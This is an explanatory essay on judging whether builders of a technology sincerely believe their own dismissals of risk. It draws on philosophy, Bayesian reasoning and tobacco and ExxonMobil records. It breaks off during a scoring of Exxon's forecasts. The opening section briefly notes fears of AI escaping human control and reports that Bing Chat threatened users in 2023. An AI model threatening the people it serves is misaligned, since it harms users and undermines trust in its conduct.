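# How to tell sincere from reputation-driven dismissals of risk by the people who build a technology

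## What a dismissal of risk can tell an outsider

A dismissal of risk is a public statement by the builder of a technology that a feared harm is absent, negligible or already under control. The builder may be a company, one of its executives or engineers, or a scientist in the field. Cigarette manufacturers made such statements about lung cancer, oil companies about global warming, and mobile phone companies about brain tumours. Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now make them about machines that escape human control. Some dismissals proved badly wrong, while others have held up because independent researchers later looked for the feared harm and did not find it.

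Outsiders such as customers, regulators and legislators are at a disadvantage in judging these statements, because the people who know most about a new technology are usually its makers, who also gain most when others think it safe. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, calls this a "strategic expertise context". One side has systematic knowledge that the other lacks, both sides know it, and their interests diverge enough to give the ignorant side some reason for distrust. His examples include manufacturers and consumers. The knowledge gap is large in AI, where the security think tank CNAS (2025) described technical expertise in advanced systems as concentrated in a handful of companies, with the US government trying to catch up.

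Builders also choose what to share. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft patched the faults but never published a report on what caused them.

A company's silence about a risk should be treated separately from a dismissal. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of what the world's 1,000 largest companies publish about AI risk, estimated that 62% acknowledged no such risk. Developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged the most. A retailer that never mentions AI risk may not have thought about it, so counting silence as dismissal would rank some of the least informed companies among the most dismissive.

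### Belief and truth

Whether a speaker believes a dismissal of risk is a separate question from whether the dismissal is true, but critics of industry often merge the two. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, an AI safety advocate's survey of the arguments against worrying about advanced AI, Yampolskiy (2021) recalls that oil companies rejected concerns about the climate "despite knowing better". In the same passage, he describes people whose careers, funding and stock options make it very hard for them to accept that their product may be unsafe. Companies that knew better were insincere, while a researcher who cannot accept the danger is sincere in dismissing it. Proving that sincerity would tell an outsider little about the danger itself.

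Guerrero asks two separate questions: whether experts believe their testimony is the truest thing they can say on the topic, and whether that testimony is likely to be accurate. The answers can combine in four ways.

| | The dismissal is true | The dismissal is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The speaker believes it** | Molecular biologists who, after raising an alarm about gene splicing in the 1970s, told the public that the danger was small | Mortgage-finance insiders before 2008 who shared the reassuring view of house prices that their industry was selling |
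| **The speaker does not believe it** | A manufacturer that privately suspects its product of causing disease, denies it, and turns out to have been right in public | Tobacco companies that learned from their own research that cigarettes cause cancer and paid for decades of denial |

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the ways AI could do harm, uses the standard example of tobacco to show how companies can sell a product they know to be dangerous. An insincere statement can also happen to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) explains that, under the traditional definition, a liar must believe the statement is false, but it need not actually be false. The entry cites a story by Jean-Paul Sartre in which a prisoner, trying to mislead his interrogators, tells them his comrade is hiding in a cemetery. The comrade is in fact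 there, and the guards arrest the comrade. The closest industrial case is silicone breast implants, where company files contained worried memos but the companies' denial mostly held up.

A sincere dismissal is one that the speaker believes, whether or not it is true. A reputation-driven dismissal is one that the speaker makes mainly to influence how customers, regulators, courts, investors or peers see them, whatever they believe. A dismissal can be both, because the first definition concerns belief and the second concerns motive. A press officer may repeat a reassurance to protect the share price and also believe it, or may have no view on whether it is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called speech of the latter kind "bullshit". The speaker wants to convey a certain impression and does not care whether anything they say is true, so they would give the same reassurance whether the product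 was safe or lethal.

A dismissal can also mislead without containing a false sentence. Philosophers use the term "paltering" for stating a truth in order to deceive. For example, a company may correctly announce that "no study has proved harm" while knowing from its own unpublished work that the evidence points toward harm.

The hardest speakers to classify are those who honestly hold a motivated belief, one that their interests have distorted. Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, explain that people hold certain beliefs partly because they value them, through a trade-off that is usually implicit. A dismissal that rests on such a belief is sincere but may be worth very little. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, made this point about expert witnesses and other paid specialists, whose interests can make their opinions less accurate "even if sincere".

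Goldman's evidence is an example of the funding effect, the tendency of studies paid for by an interested party to reach conclusions that suit that party. In 1999, Friedberg and colleagues compared published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports with nonprofit sponsors, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. This gap could have arisen without anyone lying. Companies may have paid only for studies of drugs they expected to do well, or researchers may have read ambiguous results in the sponsor's favour.

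### Cheap words and costly acts

To sort dismissals, an outsider needs signals, which are features that outsiders can observe and that are more common with one kind of dismissal than with another. The wording of a dismissal is usually a poor signal. Casper and colleagues describe how industry cast doubt on the science and called for more evidence before any regulation in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They invite readers to guess which of several unlabelled quotations come from those debates and which from recent ones about AI, and the guessing is hard. But a sincere sceptic would ask for more evidence in much the same words, and Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who asks for it as one camp.

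Game theorists call such statements cheap talk because a sender gives up nothing by making them and nobody can enforce them. Repeated dealings help somewhat. *The Confidence Game* (2026), a paper on how AI systems convey confidence to their users, reviews the theory. In a 1985 model by the economist Joel Sobel, a sender who will face the same audience again may communicate more honestly to build credibility. In other models, the sender has an incentive to imitate a particular type of sender because the audience is unsure which type it faces. A long record of candour is therefore welcome but ambiguous, because an honest company and one saving its credibility for a more important occasion can behave alike for years.

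An act tells more than words when it would cost a speaker who disbelieves the dismissal more than it costs one who believes it. Guerrero recalls the officials responsible for protecting China Southern Airlines from the year-2000 computer bug, who were on an aeroplane in flight as the new year began. For an official who trusted the repairs, the flight cost an evening. For one who knew that they had failed, it might have cost a life. (The flight is good evidence of belief only if the officials could have refused it. An official who flies under orders shows obedience, though the prospect of the flight is still a strong reason to do the repairs properly.)

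A revealed belief is one that an outsider infers from what people do with their own money, health or family. It can support a dismissal of risk or undermine it. Protective hedging, in which a builder guards against a harm while publicly dismissing it, undermines the dismissal, as when an oil company questions global warming but designs its platforms for higher seas.

Verbal hedging, or qualifying a claim with stated doubts, ranges or conditions, is far easier. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined companies' annual reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and found that large technology firms typically described societal risks from AI in general or hypothetical terms. Meta wrote that "there can be no assurance" that AI would benefit its business. Such a sentence protects a company from disappointed investors, and a lawyer might insist on it regardless of what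 the executives expect.

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, described in October 2023 how governments and AI companies can make their intentions credible through statements or actions that would lose them money, standing or political support if they backed down. Some of these losses come at the outset, some come in instalments, and some shrink later if the sender behaves well. CSET's remaining mechanism, "tying hands", consists of public commitments. A stated condition, which announces in advance what evidence would make the speaker change position or stop, is one such commitment. If a company names the evidence and then ignores it, its critics can point to a broken promise. They have a stronger case if the condition is a numerical threshold, because a promise to act on "credible evidence" leaves the company to judge what is credible.

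A private-public gap is a difference between what insiders say or write among themselves and what they tell the public. Private statements are also easy to make insincerely, but they have a different audience. The gap is informative because the writer of an internal memo seldom expects a regulator to read it. It is not conclusive, because companies employ people to imagine the worst, and an engineer can write a memo listing everything that might go wrong without believing that any of it will.

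### How much a sincere dismissal proves

Suppose that an outsider has somehow established that a dismissal is sincere. The amount by which this should change the outsider's mind depends on a likelihood ratio, the number of times more probable a signal is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Here the rival hypotheses are that the technology is harmless and that it is harmful, and the rule for updating is

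odds of safety afterwards = odds of safety before × P(dismissal if harmless) ÷ P(dismissal if harmful)

Suppose a technology is as likely to be harmful as harmless, and informed insiders sincerely dismiss the danger of 80% of harmless technologies and 20% of harmful ones. A sincere dismissal is then four times as likely if the technology is harmless (80 ÷ 20 = 4). Hearing one raises the odds of safety from 1:1 to 4:1, or from a 50% chance to 80%.

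If self-interest biases the insiders' beliefs, they might sincerely dismiss the danger of 55% of harmless technologies and 45% of harmful ones. The ratio then falls to about 1.2, and a dismissal raises the chance that a technology is harmless only to 55%. These insiders are as honest as the first group, but their beliefs barely track the facts, and sincerity is evidence only to the extent that beliefs do.

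Outsiders seldom know whether a dismissal is sincere. If half of all builders say what they believe and the other half dismiss every danger whatever they believe, the public will hear well-informed insiders dismiss the risks of 90% of harmless technologies and 60% of harmful ones, a ratio of 1.5. The same arithmetic applies to the biased insiders.

| Insiders who dismiss sincerely | Chance of safety if the outsider knows the dismissal is sincere | Chance of safety if half of builders would dismiss anything |
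|---|---|---|
| 80% of harmless technologies, 20% of harmful ones | 80% | 60% |
| 55% of harmless technologies, 45% of harmful ones | 55% | 52% |

In an illustrative example, proof that a dismissal is sincere shifts an outsider's estimate of the risk by twenty percentage points if insiders judge well, but by only about three if self-interest has biased their judgement. In general, finding out who is lying is useful mainly in fields where the honest speakers know what they are talking about.

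Insiders' interests tend to push them toward believing their product is safe, so their doubt can be more telling than their confidence. If they believe in the safety of 95% of harmless products and 75% of harmful ones, they are less than 1.3 times as likely to be confident when a product is harmless as when it is harmful. They doubt the other 5% and 25%, so doubt is five times as likely when the product is harmful.

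A second insider's assurance adds evidence only if it doesn't simply repeat the first. Goldman considers two experts, X and Y, who both believe a claim. Their combined ratio is the ratio for X alone multiplied by a second ratio, which compares how likely Y is to share X's belief when the claim is true with how likely Y is to share it when the claim is false. If Y would follow X equally often either way, the second ratio is 1 and Y adds nothing. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Two independent insiders with a ratio of 4 each would together raise the chance of safety from 50% to 94%. Ten executives who all rely on one company toxicologist with a ratio of 4 would raise it only to 80%, the same as one insider. Executives who share an employer, a data set and a stock-option plan are likely to be closer to the ten executives than to the two independent insiders.

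The outsider still needs to know how well builders' beliefs match the facts. Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, because a claim that only specialists can assess today may become one that anybody can check. For example, few people can calculate an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone in the right town can see whether it happens on the day. Guerrero is less hopeful, since many experts have no usable record. Long-run dangers are especially difficult, because a decision may be needed before anyone can check the predictions. Older technologies can supply some of the missing record, because their dangers have had time to appear or fail to appear.

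### The seven cases

The historical evidence comes from seven technologies and products whose builders dismissed a risk. The dismissals proved wrong for cigarettes, fossil fuels, mortgage securities and chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerant and spray-can gases that damaged the ozone layer. They have largely held up for silicone breast implants, mobile phones and recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. Each case had to have a known outcome or strong evidence, enough surviving records to compare what the builders said with what they did or wrote elsewhere, and a different signal from the other cases. In one case, for example, the signal is a stated condition, and in another it is insiders' own investments. The four-to-three split results from these choices, so it doesn't show how often dismissals fail.

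The main bias in the evidence comes from the courts. Internal documents usually reach the public because somebody sued the company and obtained its files. Lawsuits follow alleged harm, so the files of companies whose products nobody blamed for harm mostly stay closed, and plaintiffs' lawyers who get access have an incentive to publicise the worst pages. Historians can often find private doubts behind a false dismissal, but they can rarely tell how common similar doubts were at companies whose dismissals proved correct. Without knowing that, nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio for a damaging memo, and the memo tends to look like stronger evidence of harm than it is. The silicone implant case is valuable because litigation opened the files of an industry whose denial turned out to be mostly right.

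## Cigarettes: companies that accepted the evidence in private

Lawsuits have opened the tobacco companies' files more fully than those of almost any other industry, so outsiders can compare decades of public dismissals with what insiders wrote at the time. Company scientists accepted the link between smoking and lung cancer within a few years of the first strong studies. It is harder to establish what the executives who approved the dismissals believed, and the companies were still disputing this in court in 2010.

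### The Frank Statement

By 1950, several research groups in Britain and the United States had found that heavy smokers developed lung cancer far more often than other people, and that the risk rose with years of smoking. These surveys left open the possibility that some other difference between smokers and nonsmokers caused the disease, but a 1953 experiment made that harder to argue. According to the Cancer Research Institute's *Smoke Screens*, Ernest Wynder, Evarts Graham and colleagues painted tobacco tar on the backs of mice, and 44% of the animals developed cancer. In Time's *Medicine*, the surgeon Alton Ochsner called the result proof "beyond any doubt" that tar contained a cancer-causing agent.

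In December 1953, the presidents of five cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proof Brief for the United States of America*, filed in 2007 in the fraud case described below, recounts that the firm first tried to get the companies to agree not to advertise their brands as less risky than the others. A planning memo ruled out any claim that a filter or special tobacco made a brand "less likely to cause you-know-what". The joke shows that everyone in the room knew about the accusation, but it doesn't show that they accepted it.

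The companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" on January 4, 1954. According to an industry archive's note headed *Jan. 4, 1954*, 14 companies and trade associations sponsored the full-page advertisement, which ran in more than 400 newspapers and was aimed at an estimated 43 million Americans. The sponsors said they believed their products were "not injurious to health". They also said that the authorities disagreed about the cause of lung cancer and that nobody had proved cigarettes were one of the causes. They promised to cooperate with public health officials and, in a pledge that PBS reproduces, to fund research under "a scientist of unimpeachable integrity" with a board of disinterested advisers.

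Parts of the advertisement were defensible when it appeared. Gladys Kessler, the federal judge who decided the fraud case, later dated the scientific consensus to 1964, when the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. The historian Allan Brandt, testifying for the government, dated it to the 1950s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trial Focuses on History of Smoking-Cancer Link*. On Kessler's dating, the claim that authorities disagreed was true in 1954, though the sponsors may still have used it to mislead. Their claim about what they themselves believed could be tested only against their private papers.

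### Three private documents

Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, completed a survey of the published cancer research for the company on February 2, 1953, eleven months before the advertisement. He concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a relationship between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. His survey proves that one of the sponsors employed a scientist who had read the evidence and found it persuasive, but not that the company's president had read the survey or agreed with it. Teague ran no experiments for the survey, and he could have accepted that smoking and lung cancer were related without accepting that smoking caused the disease.

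In 1962, another Reynolds chemist, Alan Rodgman, went further, calling the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant". According to SourceWatch's *1962 Analysis of the Smoking and Health Problem*, he asked whether Reynolds, if it was pleading "not guilty", could justify withholding its data on smoke because publication might hurt it financially. A company that believed its own plea would have expected most of its data to help, so secrecy about results is a sign of insincerity, though an imperfect one because companies also keep data from competitors.

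The second document is a report to British tobacco manufacturers by three scientists from the industry, H.R. Bentley, D.G.I. Felton and W.W. Reid, who toured the United States and Canada in April and May 1958. They met company researchers, people connected with the industry's joint research committee and independent scientists. They wrote that, with one exception, everyone they had met believed that smoking causes lung cancer. By "causes" they meant that smoking was an indispensable link in some chain of events leading to the disease.

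This report is the best evidence of belief among the three documents. Its authors were colleagues of the people they described and had no obvious motive to exaggerate, and their readers needed an accurate picture. But the report is secondhand, and the visitors mostly met scientists, so they could not speak for the company presidents. Their definition of causation was also loose enough that someone with serious doubts about the mechanism could accept it.

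Patrick O'Neil-Dunne, technical director of the British manufacturer Rothmans, said much the same in public that year when he declared that nobody could any longer refute the statistical evidence linking lung cancer with heavy smoking. Time's *Tobacco* explained that Rothmans was promoting its own filter brand at the industry's expense, which was the kind of competition the Plaza Hotel agreement had been designed to prevent. An admission of risk can therefore be as commercially motivated as a dismissal.

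The third and most famous document contains the sentence "Doubt is our product". Writers sometimes attribute it to Philip Morris or to the industry as a whole. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* attributes it to Brown & Williamson and dates it to 1969, although the Justice Department's brief dates it to 1967. Its author is unknown. It was an internal proposal to put defensive text about smoking and health into cigarette advertisements, and it described doubt as the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind.

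People who quote the memo usually leave out the next part, where its author wrote that once the company had established a controversy, it would have an opportunity to put across "the real facts about smoking and health". Someone who wrote this to colleagues may have thought the real facts favoured cigarettes. The memo is therefore strong evidence that the company's dismissals were reputation-driven, but weak evidence that anyone disbelieved them. It also doesn't show what other companies intended.

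In a memo of May 1, 1972, Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the Tobacco Institute, the manufacturers' trade association, told its president that the industry had defended itself for nearly twenty years with a single strategy. SourceWatch quotes his description of it as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". A company that raises doubt is harder to prove wrong than one that flatly denies the charge, and it needs only a few unresolved questions, which every science has. Oil companies later stressed uncertainty about the climate in a similar way.

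### Four decades of public doubt

The Tobacco Institute was the industry's main public voice, and member companies paid it more than $600 million between 1958 and 1999. In a 1970 advertisement in the *Washington Post*, it announced that, after 20 years of research, the question about smoking and health was "still a question". Individual companies said the same publicly while their own staff wrote otherwise.

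| Company | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| R.J. Reynolds | 1956: company scientists call the presence of cancer-causing compounds in smoke "well established" | 1984: a press release calls the link with disease "an open scientific controversy" |
| Philip Morris | 1958: the research director writes that evidence is building up that heavy smoking contributes to lung cancer | 1967: the general counsel declares that nobody has found an ingredient in tobacco or smoke that causes human disease |
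| Philip Morris | 1969: the head of research informs the president, Joseph Cullman III, about harm to babies | 1971: Cullman denies on television that smoking endangers pregnant women or their infants |
| Brown & Williamson | 1963: the general counsel, Addison Yeaman, writes that nicotine is addictive | 1994: the chief executive testifies to believing that it is not |

The Cullman pair is the most damaging because Cullman himself received the information he later contradicted. The Reynolds pair is weaker because its statements came from different people, 28 years apart. The statement by Philip Morris's general counsel looks more like paltering than lying. The general counsel chose words that a lawyer could defend, since researchers could show that smoke caused cancer without showing which ingredient was responsible in humans.

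The last public statement in the table is from April 14, 1994, when the chief executives of seven tobacco companies testified under oath to a US House subcommittee. Each said they believed nicotine was not addictive. The Justice Department investigated possible perjury but brought no charges. Because the executives had testified about their beliefs, a prosecutor would have had to prove what each of them really thought, not just that nicotine was addictive.

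Internal papers reached the public soon afterwards. Merrell Williams, who worked for a law firm representing Brown & Williamson, had secretly copied the company's documents. According to Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo*, the documents went to Congress, and someone calling himself "Mr. Butts" sent them anonymously to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. In July 1995, the medical journal *JAMA* published a series of articles about them, beginning with *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995). Lawsuits by the states, especially Minnesota, then forced the companies to release tens of millions of pages.

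Even this record has gaps. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*, the court fined Philip Morris $2.75 million in 2004 because eleven of its executives and officers had violated an order to preserve evidence. Nobody can know whether the missing material included incriminating messages, harmless ones, or evidence that an executive sincerely disbelieved the science.

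### The racketeering judgment

The US government sued the companies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a law Congress wrote to fight organised crime. The case was civil, so no executive faced prison. Kessler heard it without a jury over nine months, with 84 witnesses in court, written testimony from 162 and nearly 14,000 exhibits.

Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, made 4,088 findings of fact and concluded that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public. They had falsely denied that smoking causes disease, that nicotine is addictive and that secondhand smoke is harmful. They had also sold "light" cigarettes as less dangerous and suppressed research. But the government failed to prove its allegation that the companies had deliberately kept less hazardous cigarettes off the market, the Los Angeles Times reported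 in *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*.

Her findings about the 1950s are more careful than the popular account. She found that before 1964 the evidence was growing but scientists had not reached a consensus, and that the companies "internally recognized" this evidence while denying it in public. She therefore did not need to find that every executive was certain in 1954. The gap between private and public statements widened as the evidence improved, because the companies' private documents changed while their public position hardly did.

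In *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), the D.C. Circuit upheld most of the judgment, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010. One manufacturer, Liggett, escaped the court's orders because it had already broken with the others by admitting that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, and by helping the government's lawyers. The rest had to publish corrective statements about the dangers of smoking, which finally ran in 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

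### Signals outsiders could see earlier

Most of these documents were secret during the dispute, so a smoker in 1965 had to judge the companies by what they did openly.

Executives' own smoking is weaker evidence of their beliefs than it seems. About half of American men smoked in the mid-1960s, and executives had reasons to be seen with their company's brand. Suppose the smoking rate was 60% among executives who thought cigarettes were harmless and 50% among those who accepted the danger. Learning that an executive smoked would then multiply the odds that they thought cigarettes were harmless by only 1.2. Addiction also made it hard for executives who changed their minds to quit, so quitting was stronger evidence of what an executive believed than continuing to smoke.

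At the 1994 hearing, the executives also said that they would rather their own children did not smoke. Parents who really thought cigarettes were harmless and not addictive would have had little reason to prefer that. But the executives were speaking to legislators worried about teenage smoking, and giving this answer did them no harm.

The research programme was a better signal, although it took some effort to interpret. The companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, as they had promised. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* notes that Hill & Knowlton ran the committee and housed it one floor below its own offices. The scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a distinguished geneticist. In the committee's 1960 paper *A Brief Review*, Little called the statistical evidence inconclusive and warned that treating the case as closed would harm medical research.

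Little may well have meant it. A company can find a scientist who already has doubts and pay to publish them, without asking anyone to lie. Much of the committee's money went to general research on cancer, which could produce good science for decades without settling whether cigarettes caused the disease. In the same 1963 memo in which he called nicotine addictive, Yeaman told colleagues that the committee had begun as a public relations gesture and had operated as one. The committee later became the Council for Tobacco Research, which also paid for "special projects" intended to produce favourable results and friendly witnesses for trials. These projects went beyond the ordinary funding effect, because they were meant to help the companies in court.

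Lawyers had unusual power over this work. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) examined their role in choosing which outside projects the industry paid for. An undated trade commentary in the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Smoking and health a potpourri of industry thought* (2025) calls attorneys the "final censor" of what the industry said on health. Any company facing lawsuits will ask lawyers to check its advertisements, whether or not it is guilty. Letting them choose the experiments is more suspicious, because it suggests that managers expected some results to hurt the company. The appeals court cited direct evidence of that expectation in internal documents, which show that the companies treated research on secondhand smoke as sensitive partly because it might produce unfavourable results.

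The promise to cooperate with public health officials required little of the companies when they made it, but the public could later check whether they kept it. In January 1964, less than three weeks after the Surgeon General's report, George Weissman, president of the Philip Morris tobacco company, sent a confidential memo to Cullman, then its chief executive. SourceWatch's *Countering the 1964 U.S. Surgeon General's Report on Smoking* quotes Weissman calling the report a "propaganda blast". He proposed giving smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking". The memo was secret, but the public could see the industry dispute the report instead of helping to spread its message.

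The companies also never said what proof would satisfy them. They rejected surveys by arguing that statistics could not establish a cause, and animal experiments by arguing that mice were not people. Only a study that randomly assigned people to smoke for decades could have answered both objections, and no ethics committee would allow one. In 1997, the chief executive of Philip Morris's parent company, later renamed Altria, said that he would "probably" shut the company down if anyone showed that smoking caused lung cancer. He did not say what kind of study would show this, how strong the result would have to be, or who would judge it. The Surgeon General had regarded the question as settled since 1964.

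### Whether the executives believed it

The companies' lawyers defended their clients' sincerity at every stage. In its petition to the Supreme Court, R.J. Reynolds (2010) argued that no one connected with the companies had been found to have said anything they believed to be false. Altria Group's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2010) asked whether a corporation can intend to defraud when no particular person in it does. The objection has force because a chemist may know that a product is dangerous while the chief executive honestly thinks it safe. Combining the chemist's knowledge with the executive's words would then attribute a lie to the company even though neither person had lied.

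The appeals court agreed in part. It doubted that a company can have a "collective intent", and held that fraud depends on the intent of the officers who made, ordered or approved a statement. But a judge may infer what those officers knew from the circumstances. Health research was central to the companies' business, and they had acknowledged its results in internal memos for decades, so Kessler could reasonably conclude that senior executives knew of them. The court also held that reckless disregard for the truth was enough, which covers Frankfurt's bullshitter, so a finding of fraud doesn't establish that every executive privately believed that cigarettes kill.

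Some of the evidence concerns individuals. William Farone, who directed applied research at Philip Morris, testified that he had never met a scientist there who said that smoking does not cause disease. When he discussed the evidence with executives, they talked about how the company should respond and did not dispute the evidence itself. Farone was a government witness describing conversations from years earlier, but Kessler found him credible, and documents also show that staff warned senior executives. In 1977, a company lawyer warned Cullman that a jointly funded project had concluded that smoke causes emphysema. William Kloepfer, who ran public relations at the Tobacco Institute, told its president that the industry's basic position was open to the charge of "making false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes".

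Weissman is harder to classify. He called the Surgeon General's findings propaganda in a confidential memo to his own chief executive, which he had little need to do if he privately accepted them, so the insult is some evidence that he really disbelieved them. If he did, his disbelief was motivated, and he was also planning how to reassure smokers. A smoker in 1964 would have learned almost nothing about lung cancer from knowing that Weissman was sincere, because his opinion had not followed the evidence. His company's own research director had found that evidence mounting six years earlier.

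## Oil companies and climate change: internal forecasts and precautions

ExxonMobil's records are better for comparing a company's private and public statements than those of any cigarette maker. Its scientists studied global warming for decades, wrote memos to managers about it and published papers in journals, while the company paid for newspaper advertisements that questioned the science. Researchers have counted how often human-caused warming was accepted in each kind of document, and have compared the scientists' forecasts with the temperatures that followed. Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until they merged in 1999, which complicates some of the comparisons.

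### What Exxon's scientists told its managers

In a 1965 speech, the president of the American Petroleum Institute, the main US oil trade association, told member companies that President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers thought fossil fuels could change the climate significantly by the end of the century. *Brief of Amici Curiae* (Brulle, Franta and colleagues, 2026), a court filing that supports a lawsuit against the industry, quotes the speech. The warning came from the government, so it gave the companies no private knowledge.

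Exxon began its own work on climate change in the late 1970s. James Black, a senior company scientist, briefed the management committee on the greenhouse effect and warned that the need for hard decisions about energy might become critical within five to ten years. In 1982, a briefing paper that circulated widely among managers estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by about 1.3 to 3.1°C. The paper accepted the theory and questioned only whether its effects were visible yet, noting that nobody had unambiguous evidence of warming and that it was unlikely to be detected before 1995.

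Unlike the early tobacco documents, these briefings show that the scientists' assessment reached senior management, but they don't show that the managers agreed with it. In August 1988, Exxon spokesman Joseph Carlson wrote that the company should "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science of the enhanced greenhouse effect. Like the tobacco memo about doubt, Carlson's memo is better evidence of a communications strategy than of what anyone believed.

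### Counting acknowledgements and doubts

After journalists published many of the internal documents in 2015, ExxonMobil accused them of picking out damaging sentences and invited the public to read all the documents. In response, Supran and Oreskes (2017) collected 187 documents for *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*. These included 36 "advertorials" from *The New York Times*, which were paid advertisements written in the style of opinion articles.

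They marked the passages in each document that accepted or questioned whether warming was real and human-caused, then labelled the whole document as acknowledging human-caused warming, doubting it, doing both or taking no position. They treated doubt about whether the world was warming as reasonable up to 1990, and doubt about whether people were responsible as reasonable up to 1995, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific body, first reached those conclusions in those years. One of the two researchers coded all the documents. Both independently coded a random sample of 36 and gave the same overall label 89% of the time.

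| Type of document | Total | Took a position on human-caused warming | Of those, acknowledged it | Of the total, doubted that limiting warming was feasible or worth the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 83% | 3% |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80% | 9% |
| Speeches, pamphlets and other publications | 47 | 35 | 66% | 19% |
| Newspaper advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% | 64% |

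Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 (81%) expressed only doubt. In one from 1997, Mobil wrote that "we still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play", two years after the IPCC found a human influence on the climate. In another, from 2000, ExxonMobil stressed natural variation by using the ocean scientist Lloyd Keigwin's reconstruction of temperatures in the Sargasso Sea, a part of the North Atlantic. Keigwin called this "very misleading", because one patch of ocean cannot represent the whole planet. The advertisement is close to paltering, since it used real data to give a false impression.

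The 80% figure for internal documents depends heavily on the allowance for reasonable doubt. Without it, only three of the 18 internal documents that took a position acknowledged human-caused warming without also expressing doubt, while four expressed only doubt and eleven did both. "Exxon knew" is therefore too simple a summary of the early 1980s. Exxon's scientists knew what other climate scientists knew, including how much was unsettled. Even without the allowance, the internal documents still differ from the advertisements, because most of them acknowledged human-caused warming and the advertisements left that out.

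The dates are a more serious problem. All but two of the internal documents predate the IPCC's 1990 report, whereas the advertorials ran from 1989 to 2004. Employees who wrote in the early 1980s could have changed their minds by the time the advertorials appeared, up to two decades later. The journal papers make that unlikely. Haroon Kheshgi, the company's principal climate scientist, contributed to the chapter of the IPCC's 1995 report that found a human influence on the climate. He then co-wrote the summary of its 2001 report, which attributed most of the previous 50 years' warming to people. During these years, the company kept publishing doubts in newspapers.

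Outsiders could have seen this part of the gap without a lawsuit by comparing the company's papers with its advertisements, but few would have tried. Other researchers had cited the typical peer-reviewed paper 21 times, which suggests that at most a few hundred people read it, while the advertorials reached millions.

### ExxonMobil's objections to the count

ExxonMobil first replied that it had researched the climate openly, and listed more than 50 peer-reviewed articles as evidence. This is true, and Supran and Oreskes agree that the company contributed to climate science and did not suppress it. In *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2017), they complained that the company was answering an accusation they had never made. Its open research does distinguish Exxon from the cigarette companies, whose lawyers helped choose which studies to fund. But it cannot excuse the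 advertisements, because accurate journal papers don't inform newspaper readers who never read them.

The company also objected that the study treated Exxon and Mobil as one company. The internal documents were mostly Exxon's, while Mobil had placed the advertorials that ran before the merger, so part of the gap between them might have been a difference of opinion between rival companies. In a 2020 addendum, Supran and Oreskes searched more widely and examined 1,448 advertisements. Of the 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position, 72% expressed doubt, compared with 81% in the original study. They also reported that Mobil had been doing mainstream climate research while it ran its advertisements, that Exxon had promoted doubt too, and that the doubt continued after the merger.

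Mobil's own papers are better evidence for the 1990s. In 1995, Mobil helped write a primer for the Global Climate Coalition, a lobbying group of energy and car companies. The draft rejected climate contrarians' theories as unconvincing. According to Brulle and colleagues, the coalition removed that passage before publication. In 1997, Mobil ran the advertisement in which it claimed not to know what role greenhouse gases might play.

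The third objection concerned the coding. *Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (Swarup, 2020) challenged the analysis in the journal that had published it. Vijay Swarup was an ExxonMobil vice president, but that does not make the criticism wrong. Deciding whether a paragraph expresses doubt takes judgement, and agreement between two co-authors is less reassuring than agreement between independent coders. Supran and Oreskes have also taken sides, as both have given expert help in lawsuits against the industry. The Rockefeller Family Fund, which also helped pay for newspaper investigations of ExxonMobil, supported their study. The funding effect is therefore a reason for caution here, as it is with industry research.

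However, the result is robust to a fair amount of bias. Even if five of the 21 advertorials coded as expressing doubt had really acknowledged human-caused warming, 62% of the advertorials that took a position would still have expressed doubt. The documents are also public, so a critic can recode them.

### Scoring the forecasts

Temperature forecasts are less ambiguous than text can be. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared every forecast they could find in the company's records with what happened. They found 16, dating from 1977 to 2003, in seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed papers. Twelve came from models that company scientists had built or run themselves, usually with academic partners. The other four were outside researchers' results that the company's scientists had reported.

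They scored each projection from its publication until 2019 or its final year, whichever came first. The first test compared the projected rate of warming per decade with the observed rate. A projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero, meaning that the data were consistent with a match.

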